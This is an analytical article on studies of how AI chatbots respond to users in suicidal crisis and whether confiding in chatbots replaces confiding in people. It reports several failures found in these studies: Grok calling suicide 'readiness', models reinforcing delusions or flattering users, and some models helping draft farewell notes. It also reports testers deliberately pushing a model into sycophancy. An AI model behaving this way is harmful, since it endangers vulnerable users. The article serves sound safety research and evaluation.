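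The test favours the kind of long reply that Reiley criticised. Longer replies scored higher because they had more room to satisfy items, so a chatbot could raise its score by adding advice that users don't take in. The top-ranked model wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model. After an adjustment for length, it ranked seventh.

Meta, which makes the winning Muse model, bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025, and a Meta model was one of the three judges. But a second panel without a Meta judge ranked the same five models at the top, in the same order.

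### The 35% figure

TIME's summary of its article on the results, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), said that chatbots frequently fail to refer users to resources. The study's main figure on this is 35.3%, which is easy to misread as the share of suicidal users who get no referral.

Models satisfied every item about recognising the crisis in 36,337 conversations. In 12,824 of those, or 35.3%, they missed at least one item about resources. The missed item could be a particular service or safety step, so the reply might still have named 988.

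The researchers examined a random sample of 200 of these incomplete cases. In 77% the model named a crisis line or emergency service, and in 94.5% it offered some route to human help. The other 5.5% offered none. By that estimate, models offered no route to human help in about 2% of the conversations in which they fully recognised the crisis (5.5% of 35.3%).

That calculation leaves out the roughly one-third of conversations in which a model missed at least one recognition item. Some of those misses are debatable. Clinicians agreed least on these items because the instructions were unclear about whether a reply had to name the distress or could simply respond to it.

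The grading rule also affects the result, because the judges credited only the last reply. In 21% of the longer conversations in the sample, the model had offered a route to help earlier but not in that reply. Repeating a hotline in every message could feel like a brush-off to someone who has already received it, but a person whose danger has increased may need to hear it again.

Rein and colleagues cite a separate study that used different conversations and judges and also found models better at recognising a crisis than at acting on it. Ursula Whiteside, who read Rottenberg's log for NPR, co-wrote that study.

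### Simulated patients

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) used simulated users to study how a conversation changes a chatbot's behaviour, which scripts of three messages can't show. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played 30 characters, each combining one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, with one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to confirm a belief or approve a risky action.

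Each character had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total. A typical conversation had eight exchanges, and none had more than ten. Claude Opus 4.5 scored whole conversations from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk, and Sonnet 4.5 itself scored the individual replies. Poor handling of self-harm was only one of the 13 risks, so the results concern vulnerable users in general more than suicidal ones.

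Concerning behaviour was worst with simulated users who had mania or psychosis, and intermediate with depression. It increased as conversations went on, though more gradually with depression. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. Claude models were also used to simulate the users and grade the replies, which could have favoured it, but it still did best when the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5 for both.

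The researchers call the main pattern a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (2026), an earlier version of the study, gives an example for depression in which the user expresses hopelessness and self-blame, and the chatbot agrees or treats withdrawal as understandable. The user feels understood, withdraws further and comes back for more of the same. Many of the replies in such a loop would look kind in a single-message test. Reiley believes something like this loop happened to her daughter, although the published exchanges don't show it.

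The simulated users were told to provoke a failure, so their persistence may partly explain the increase in risk. But according to a University of Oxford summary of the study, later exchanges became safer when the researchers replaced one concerning reply early in a conversation. This suggests that the chatbot's earlier replies contribute to the problem, as one would expect of a model that works by continuing the preceding text. The university also warns against using the results to estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

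The weakest part of this method may be the standard for judging each reply. In the Nature Medicine study, 27 clinicians rated 488 exchanges. Their ratings of concerning behaviour correlated at 0.49 with the automated judge's and 0.41 with one another's. The judge is therefore about as reliable as another clinician, but clinicians don't agree very closely. DistressBench asked three clinicians to rate the safety of every reply in a conversation, but dropped the measure after finding that their agreement was barely above chance.

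### Longer conversations

The company Mpathic ran longer tests, using 300 clinician-designed role plays of 10 to 15 turns each. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases.

Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested five models in conversations of more than 100 turns with a simulated user called Lee, who was depressed, withdrawn and losing touch with reality. According to Tech and Business, the models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and Grok and Gemini did worst on safety. Grok presented suicide to Lee as a form of "readiness", according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'*, while Claude urged Lee to log off and GPT-5.2 refused to draft a letter based on the delusion.

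DistressBench comes with 20 transcripts of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers tried to draw a small Google model into bad behaviour. They succeeded in 18, most often by getting it to flatter or go along with them. Because the testers were deliberately trying to make the model fail, this isn't a failure rate for ordinary users.

Even 100 turns is short compared with Rottenberg's log. The test conversations are also almost entirely about distress, whereas most of her log is about everyday tasks. Those tasks might make a model more likely to treat the next request as another task. None of these studies tested that, but the next one found something similar.

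### Help with farewell notes

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published the largest of these evaluations on 31 August 2026. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users in crisis and 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges scored 14 kinds of behaviour, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

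OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude, and Transluce used this to make the simulated users more realistic. This cooperation improved the test but made it less independent. Transluce has published its transcripts and a template of its agreements with the companies.

It found almost no cases in which the newest models endorsed or facilitated suicide, and these models more often helped users connect with other people. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other older models.

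The remaining problems usually arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models would still write fiction that seemed to be about the user's own suicide, and some occasionally helped with farewell notes to loved ones. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios (*Study*, 2026) that models aren't good at detecting distress in such requests and "they'll still help with the task".

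Rottenberg's third request for a note, which resembled ordinary editing, probably succeeded for the same reason. Transluce's finding suggests that more than a year after her death, some models would still help someone with such a note, though less often than before.

Axios also reports that models increasingly combine helpful and harmful behaviour in the same reply. A model may urge a user to seek support and then write the note anyway. That reply would pass a test that only checks for a hotline but fail one that only checks for harmful content. It is still an improvement on older models, which more often supplied the harmful material without expressing concern.

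GPT-4o is no longer in ChatGPT, where it may have behaved differently, so Transluce could test it only through the service for developers. For current models, Transluce found that replies in the consumer apps were not generally safer than those from the developer service, apart from the apps' banners displaying crisis resources. This makes tests through the developer service more informative about what ordinary users see.

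### A crisis banner that did not always appear

A February 2026 study in Nature Medicine tested one of these banners in ChatGPT Health, a tool that OpenAI had launched in January. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai mainly examined whether the tool sent people to the right level of medical care. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* reports that the tool's crisis alerts appeared inconsistently when users described specific plans for self-harm.

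Moen gives the figure as 4 of 14 written cases involving suicidal thoughts. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 58%, even if the cases were a fair sample. The written reply may also have included a crisis line when the banner was missing. But a person who is too upset to read a long reply might still see a banner, and it should be most reliable for people with a suicide plan.

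### Whether chatbots became safer within a year

NPR wrote in August 2026 that most companies had tightened their safeguards in the past year, so that their chatbots no longer encourage suicide or advise users on methods. The experts it interviewed were less reassuring. Vaile Wright said that safeguards "start to fail", and Holly Wilcox said that chatbots do not connect people at risk with the right kind of help.

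The independent tests mostly support NPR on encouragement and methods. Transluce found very little of either in the newest models, and the Nature Medicine study of simulated patients found lower risk in newer versions from most companies. Grok's reply to Lee, in a study released in April 2026, was an exception, which NPR's wording allowed for with "most".

Newer models do not always score higher, though. On DistressBench, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 84.9%, down from 88.4% for version 1.2. Some of OpenAI's self-harm scores have also dropped from one model to the next.

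The clearest improvements also concern failures that do not appear in Rottenberg's published exchanges. The greater tendency to connect users with other people is more relevant to her case, since Whiteside thought ChatGPT should have helped Rottenberg find a way to tell someone. DistressBench suggests that models still fall short on this kind of practical help.

### Whether referral is the right measure

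ChatGPT referred Rottenberg to 988 and repeatedly told her to see a therapist. She already had a therapist, from whom she was hiding her suicidal thoughts.

Harry's six-step reply would probably do well on DistressBench, since it seems to lack only the disclaimer. The reply to Rottenberg's November plan, at least as Reiley printed it, would do worse because it did not repeat the crisis number.

That second reply might not lose marks for failing to ask about her plan, because risk assessment is not one of the test's seven types of checklist item. A clinician could still have added a question about plans or means to a particular checklist. Rein and colleagues acknowledge that they have only weak evidence that their score matches clinicians' overall judgement of a reply.

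Referral is popular as a measure partly because it is easy to check. Clinicians agreed on 89.5% of the items about resources and 75.1% of those about recognising distress. A judge can see whether a reply contains 988, but has to form an opinion about whether it dealt with a person's shame. The state laws that make companies count their referrals also rely on a measure that is easy to check but doesn't show how well a reply dealt with what the person was feeling.

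Tests should still score whether a chatbot refers users to a crisis line, because that may be the only human help available to someone who has told nobody. A better test for a case like Rottenberg's would also measure what ChatGPT does after giving the number. Researchers could simulate a user who is deceiving her therapist and will explain why only if the chatbot asks. They could then count how often it asks, and how often the user leaves the conversation with the name of someone she is willing to tell and a first sentence to say to them.

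## Does confiding in a chatbot replace confiding in people?

Laura Reiley thinks ChatGPT may have kept her daughter Sophie away from people who could have helped, though she does not believe it caused Sophie's death. If Sophie had not been using the chatbot regularly, Reiley told NPR, more of her distress would probably have spilled over into her relationships with her best friend, her therapist or her parents, "and she might be alive today."

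Reiley thinks that Sophie probably told people less because of ChatGPT, and that telling them more might have kept her alive.

A chatbot could affect what a suicidal person tells others in at least three ways:

- It could replace disclosure to people, if writing to the chatbot brings enough relief that the person no longer feels a need to tell anyone.
- It could add a disclosure that would not otherwise have happened, because the person would have told nobody.
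- It could lead to disclosure, by persuading the person to tell someone or helping them find the words.

Reiley's claim holds only if confiding in ChatGPT replaced confiding in people. If Sophie would have kept silent anyway, taking ChatGPT away would only have left her more alone. But a chatbot could affect different people differently, or affect the same person differently from month to month.

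### What Rottenberg's case can show

Rottenberg's message that she had not opened up to anyone shows that she was confiding in ChatGPT rather than people, but it doesn't show that one caused the other. Her wish to spare her family gave her a reason for secrecy unrelated to chatbots.

Sophie told her parents in December that she was suicidal, after at least two months of using ChatGPT as a therapist, so the chatbot had not completely replaced people. Reiley's essay in The New York Times describes this as when her daughter "broke her pact with Harry". But the persona prompt's request for secrecy applied only to Harry, and ChatGPT's advice to talk to someone may have helped prompt the call to her parents. Nothing published connects the two, though, and she had also just resigned from a job, which could explain the timing.

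The second step of Reiley's claim is harder to support, because Sophie's parents already knew about the December crisis. But they had heard a reassuring version, and the full truth might have changed what they did. Ursula Whiteside gave NPR a more general reason to think openness helps. Speaking partly from her own experience, she said she is less likely to kill herself when she is with other people, and that telling a real person how she feels is one of the "acts of recovery".

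Reiley separately says in her essay that ChatGPT helped Sophie build a "black box" around her distress. In this account, Sophie used the chatbot to hide her distress, whether or not it also replaced a confidant. The evidence for this is better, because the list of daily habits did reassure her parents, though Sophie might have written a convincing one by herself.

One case cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. Rottenberg might have told her best friend in October, or written the same thoughts in one of the journals her parents later searched. She might also have told nobody until the night in December, or not told anyone even then. The log can't show which would have happened, because it contains only what she wrote to ChatGPT. The best available alternative is to compare what other people do with and without chatbots.

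### How often people hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians

Clients often hide suicidal thoughts from their therapists, so Sophie's silence does not need a special explanation such as ChatGPT. *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians* (Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 6,770 adults who had ever thought about suicide, across 12 countries, and asked whether they had ever denied or concealed this from a doctor or clinician. The share who said yes ranged from 7.2% in Taiwan to 48.2% in the United States.

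Other studies give somewhat lower figures, depending on how they put the question:

- Two American surveys in *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* found that about 37% of people who had felt suicidal had withheld it from a clinician.
- The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy cites research in which 31% of therapy patients had lied to or misled their therapist about suicidal thoughts at least once, and a later study in which 21% did so consistently.
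- Among 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional, 39% had never mentioned the thoughts to that person, according to Life in Mind's *Non-disclosing youth*.

By these figures, between a fifth and a half of American clients with suicidal thoughts hide them, so Rottenberg's silence towards her therapist was not unusual. The rate ranges from 7% to 48% between countries, which suggests that it depends on circumstances and that a new technology might change it. But some of the variation may be because people who rarely see a clinician have fewer chances to conceal anything from one.

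### Why they hide them

Fear of hospitalisation is one of the main reasons clients hide suicidal thoughts from their therapists. *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2020) analysed short essays by 66 therapy clients who had concealed such thoughts. Seventy percent said they feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalisation, which some expected even if they admitted only to mild thoughts. Shame and embarrassment mattered less. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if their therapist reduced or controlled the threat of hospitalisation. The researchers concluded that clients may overestimate the consequences of disclosure, and that therapists should explain clearly what would and would not lead to a hospital stay.

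In the two American surveys, the most common reason was instead embarrassment, given by about 71% to 73% of those who withheld something, followed by not wanting to be judged or lectured. But that question also covered people who had hidden abuse, depression or sexual assault. *Non-disclosing youth*, the full paper on the Australian study, reports that the most common reason there was worry that the professional would not keep the information confidential.

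People also hide such thoughts to protect others. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, an analysis of TikTok posts, found that 31% of the videos dealt with managing other people's feelings and impressions, including fears of upsetting a parent or a therapist. Rottenberg wrote something similar about her family.

Confiding in a chatbot avoids nearly all of these fears. Some people might therefore use it instead of confiding in a person, but it is just as plausible that others use it to disclose what they would never tell a person.

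One older finding favours the second possibility. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which people reported their suicidal thoughts through an app, and a researcher asked them about suicidal thoughts by telephone less than 24 hours later. Nearly 60% of those who had reported such thoughts in the app denied them on the phone. The app gave no comfort that could have replaced the conversation, so these people seem to have found it easier to tell a screen. Similarly, users of AI companions interviewed in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) described telling their companions things they felt unable or unwilling to share with anyone in their lives.

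### Secrecy before chatbots

Stacey Freedenthal, the social worker who replied to Reiley's essay on Speaking of Suicide in August 2025, thinks ChatGPT is only the newest place where people confide what they hide from others. They used to confide in diaries, unsent letters and prayers. She quotes an 1865 medical study of patients who stopped mentioning their suicidal thoughts because they had noticed that doing so got them watched more closely. Freedenthal kept her own secret partly to spare her parents from blaming themselves. She also feared that others would judge her as harshly as she judged herself, but they did not when she eventually told them.

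This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks chatbots created such secrecy, but a weaker one to Reiley, who claims only that ChatGPT made her daughter's secrecy easier to keep up. Freedenthal concedes that a diary doesn't talk back. A diary also can't thank its owner for her courage, offer to keep supporting her or improve her letters. Someone who has only a diary must go to another person if she needs a response, but someone with a chatbot may not have to.

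Freedenthal still believes that confiding in a well-behaved chatbot is better than being entirely alone with suicidal thoughts. A reader who signs as G agreed. She had lost her husband to suicide ten days before ChatGPT's release and later became suicidal. She wrote that the chatbot saved her life, partly because she could say how she felt without anyone calling the police. Another reader objected that chatbots have given people harmful advice, so nobody should assume they behave well.

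G cannot know what she would have done without ChatGPT, just as Reiley cannot know what Sophie would have done. Together, their accounts make it more likely that the effect of confiding in a chatbot depends on the person and on whether she has people around her to tell.

### How many people use chatbots this way

NPR reported that 3 in 10 American adults use digital tools for mental health, a figure from a Bipartisan Policy Center survey published as *Survey Shows Widespread Use of Apps and Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Kwon, Draper and colleagues, 2026). Of those users, 60% had used a dedicated mental health app and nearly 50% a general chatbot, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *3 in 10 adults turn to digital mental health tools*. About 15% of the whole sample had therefore used a general chatbot, which is close to the result of a poll by the health research organisation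 KFF.

NPR's other figure, for young people, comes from *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), published in JAMA Pediatrics. Pew Research Center (2026) asked more narrowly about emotional support. Ueda (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, asked about weekly use and found by far the highest rate.

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Share |
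|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues | 1,000 registered voters, December 2025 | Ever used a self-guided digital tool for mental health | About 30% |
| KFF | 1,343 adults, early 2026 | Used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year | 16% |
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 adults, February 2026 | Use chatbots for emotional support | 10% |
| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, November 2025 | Ever used a chatbot for mental health advice | 19.2% |
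| Ueda | 1,805 adults aged 18 to 49, October 2025 | Use AI for mental health concerns at least weekly | 35.3% |

Ueda recruited from a commercial online panel and warns that the sample does not represent the country, so the lower figures are probably more accurate for adults. Use is rising quickly among young people. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) gives a figure of 13.1% for the previous year. About as many young people now ask chatbots for such advice as receive counselling from a professional.

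McBain and colleagues also found that 63.3% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody they had done so. This figure covers only whether they disclosed using the chatbot, so it does not directly support Reiley. A teenager could tell her mother how miserable she feels and never mention that she also asked ChatGPT about it. In the same survey, young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had nearly twice the odds of using a chatbot for advice as those who had not. Many users are therefore already in contact with professionals, as Rottenberg was.

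### Whether users see people less

Ueda surveyed 511 people who used AI for mental health support and had seen a professional at some point, asking whether they now saw professionals more or less often than before they began using AI.

| Group | Less often | About the same | More often |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 511 | 28.4% | 57.3% | 14.3% |
| Currently seeing a professional (172) | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
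| Saw one only in the past (339) | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |
| Suicidal thoughts in the past year (120) | 30.0% | 54.2% | 15.8% |
| Heavy AI users (83) | 50.6% | 37.3% | 12.0% |

Twice as many people reported fewer visits to professionals as reported more, which fits the idea that AI replaces professionals for some users. But anyone who has stopped therapy will report fewer visits, whether they stopped because of AI, because of the cost or because they recovered. Among people still in therapy, increases outnumbered decreases. It is more worrying that half of heavy users cut back on visits, because people with suicidal thoughts had about 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users. The group of heavy users is small, though, and the survey can't show whether heavy use or the decline in visits came first.

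Counting visits would have missed Rottenberg's problem in any case. She kept seeing her therapist and told her less than the truth.

A poll of 353 users has a similar limitation, as it doesn't show whether they confide in the people they could talk to. Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else* reports that 74% would have another person to talk to if they lost access to a chatbot, while 17% would not. Rottenberg had devoted parents, a close friend and a therapist, and could truthfully have put herself in the 74%.

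The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after about a year. At the second survey, those who disclosed more to chatbots spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people reported lower well-being. The links were weak, and the researchers measured time with people only at the second survey, so those who confided more in chatbots may have had less company to begin with. Nearly two-thirds of the original group did not take the second survey, and Character.AI, which is built around fictional characters, attracts different users from ChatGPT.

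### Trials with ChatGPT

An experiment can separate cause from effect more convincingly, because researchers decide at random who uses a chatbot and how. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran one of the largest. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports on 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. They used GPT-4o, probably the same model Rottenberg used. The researchers asked everyone to chat for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to use text or voice and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked.

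People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day tended to finish the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. This is the best-known result, but participants chose how long to chat beyond five minutes, so loneliness may have led to the heavier use. Conversation topics were assigned at random and had smaller, mixed effects. Compared with open-ended chats, personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to lower dependence. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been.

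Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) also report in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. An average over all users can easily hide what happens to such a small group.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, August 2026), a new analysis of the same trial, addresses Reiley's question more directly. It looks at whom participants said they would choose to talk to about personal issues, before and after the four weeks. Participants could name both a chatbot and a human.

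| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

A month of talking to ChatGPT about personal matters made people more willing to do so again and somewhat less inclined to choose a human. Because topics were assigned at random, the personal conversations probably caused the difference from the group given impersonal topics. This is the trial's best evidence that confiding in a chatbot replaces confiding in people, but it covers only what people said they would do, and even in the personal group nearly three-quarters would still choose a human.

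Among the conversation features that Shi and colleagues examined, empathetic replies from ChatGPT were the strongest predictor that a person would not choose a human afterwards. Replies that offered support resources were also associated with a lower preference for humans. People with more troubles probably received more of both, so neither finding proves that empathy or support resources drive users away from people. But the findings also don't suggest that a referral is enough to lead a user back to human company.

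In two shorter experiments, the same team had people spend five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to the stranger. Confiding in either one can therefore make people more likely to choose it again. People who talked to a stranger also found them considerably less judgmental than they had expected. If that holds for friends and therapists, people avoid confiding partly because they overestimate how much they will be judged, and someone who always goes to the chatbot first misses the human conversation that alone can correct this mistake.

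### Taking the chatbot away

Reiley imagines Sophie's life without ChatGPT. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, one randomly chosen group for 14 days and the other for one day. They used a browser extension to block more than 30 services.

The group that went two weeks without AI became less lonely than the other group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. That would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the experiment ended, among the 442 people who answered the last survey. General emotional state and psychological well-being did not measurably change.

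Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. This suggests that a chatbot can also replace people as a source of practical help. Each time Rottenberg asked ChatGPT to fix a cover letter instead of asking her mother, a journalist, she may have lost a chance to talk about something else. This is speculation about her, but Zhao and colleagues found the effect in people whose use, like hers, was mostly practical.

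The effect was small, and it concerned loneliness and social contact, not the disclosure of suicidal thoughts. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises another experiment, a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Overall, the chatbot made no difference to loneliness or human relationships. Giving up a chatbot after years of use may have a larger effect than starting to use one for three weeks. Zhao and colleagues did find larger reductions in loneliness among people who had used ChatGPT for longer.

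### Trials of chatbots built for therapy

The most encouraging results come from a different kind of product, a chatbot called Therabot that researchers at Dartmouth College designed for treatment. *The Digital Mirror*, a review of generative AI in mental health care, describes a trial by Heinz and colleagues, published in March 2025, of 210 people with conditions such as depression and anxiety. Half could use Therabot for a month, and the others went on a waiting list. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with generalised anxiety, much more than among people on the waiting list.

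These results are for Therabot and should not be credited to ChatGPT. Clinicians helped write the conversations on which the Dartmouth team trained Therabot, and staff monitored its exchanges so that they could step in if someone seemed to be in danger. The comparison with a waiting list also favors the chatbot, because people on the list receive no attention. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a 2026 pilot of another purpose-built chatbot, in which 8% of participants set off a safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and judged that none required them to contact the person. No such staff monitored Rottenberg's conversations with Harry.

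Trials of therapy chatbots also tend to exclude people at high risk of suicide, since researchers don't want to leave them with an unproven treatment. This is sensible, but it means the trials provide the least evidence about people in Rottenberg's position. The OpenAI–MIT trial may have lost such people after enrollment, since someone in crisis is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire every day for a month. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, the final analysis kept 981, mainly because the others had missed daily tasks or surveys or had used the chatbot too little.

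A few researchers have begun to compare the two kinds of chatbot directly. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, to ChatGPT or to questionnaires alone. About 60 people per group is enough to detect a large change in mood, but not a difference in something as rare as a suicide attempt. Testing Reiley's claim would require following people who already have suicidal thoughts and recording whether they tell another person, which none of these trials did.
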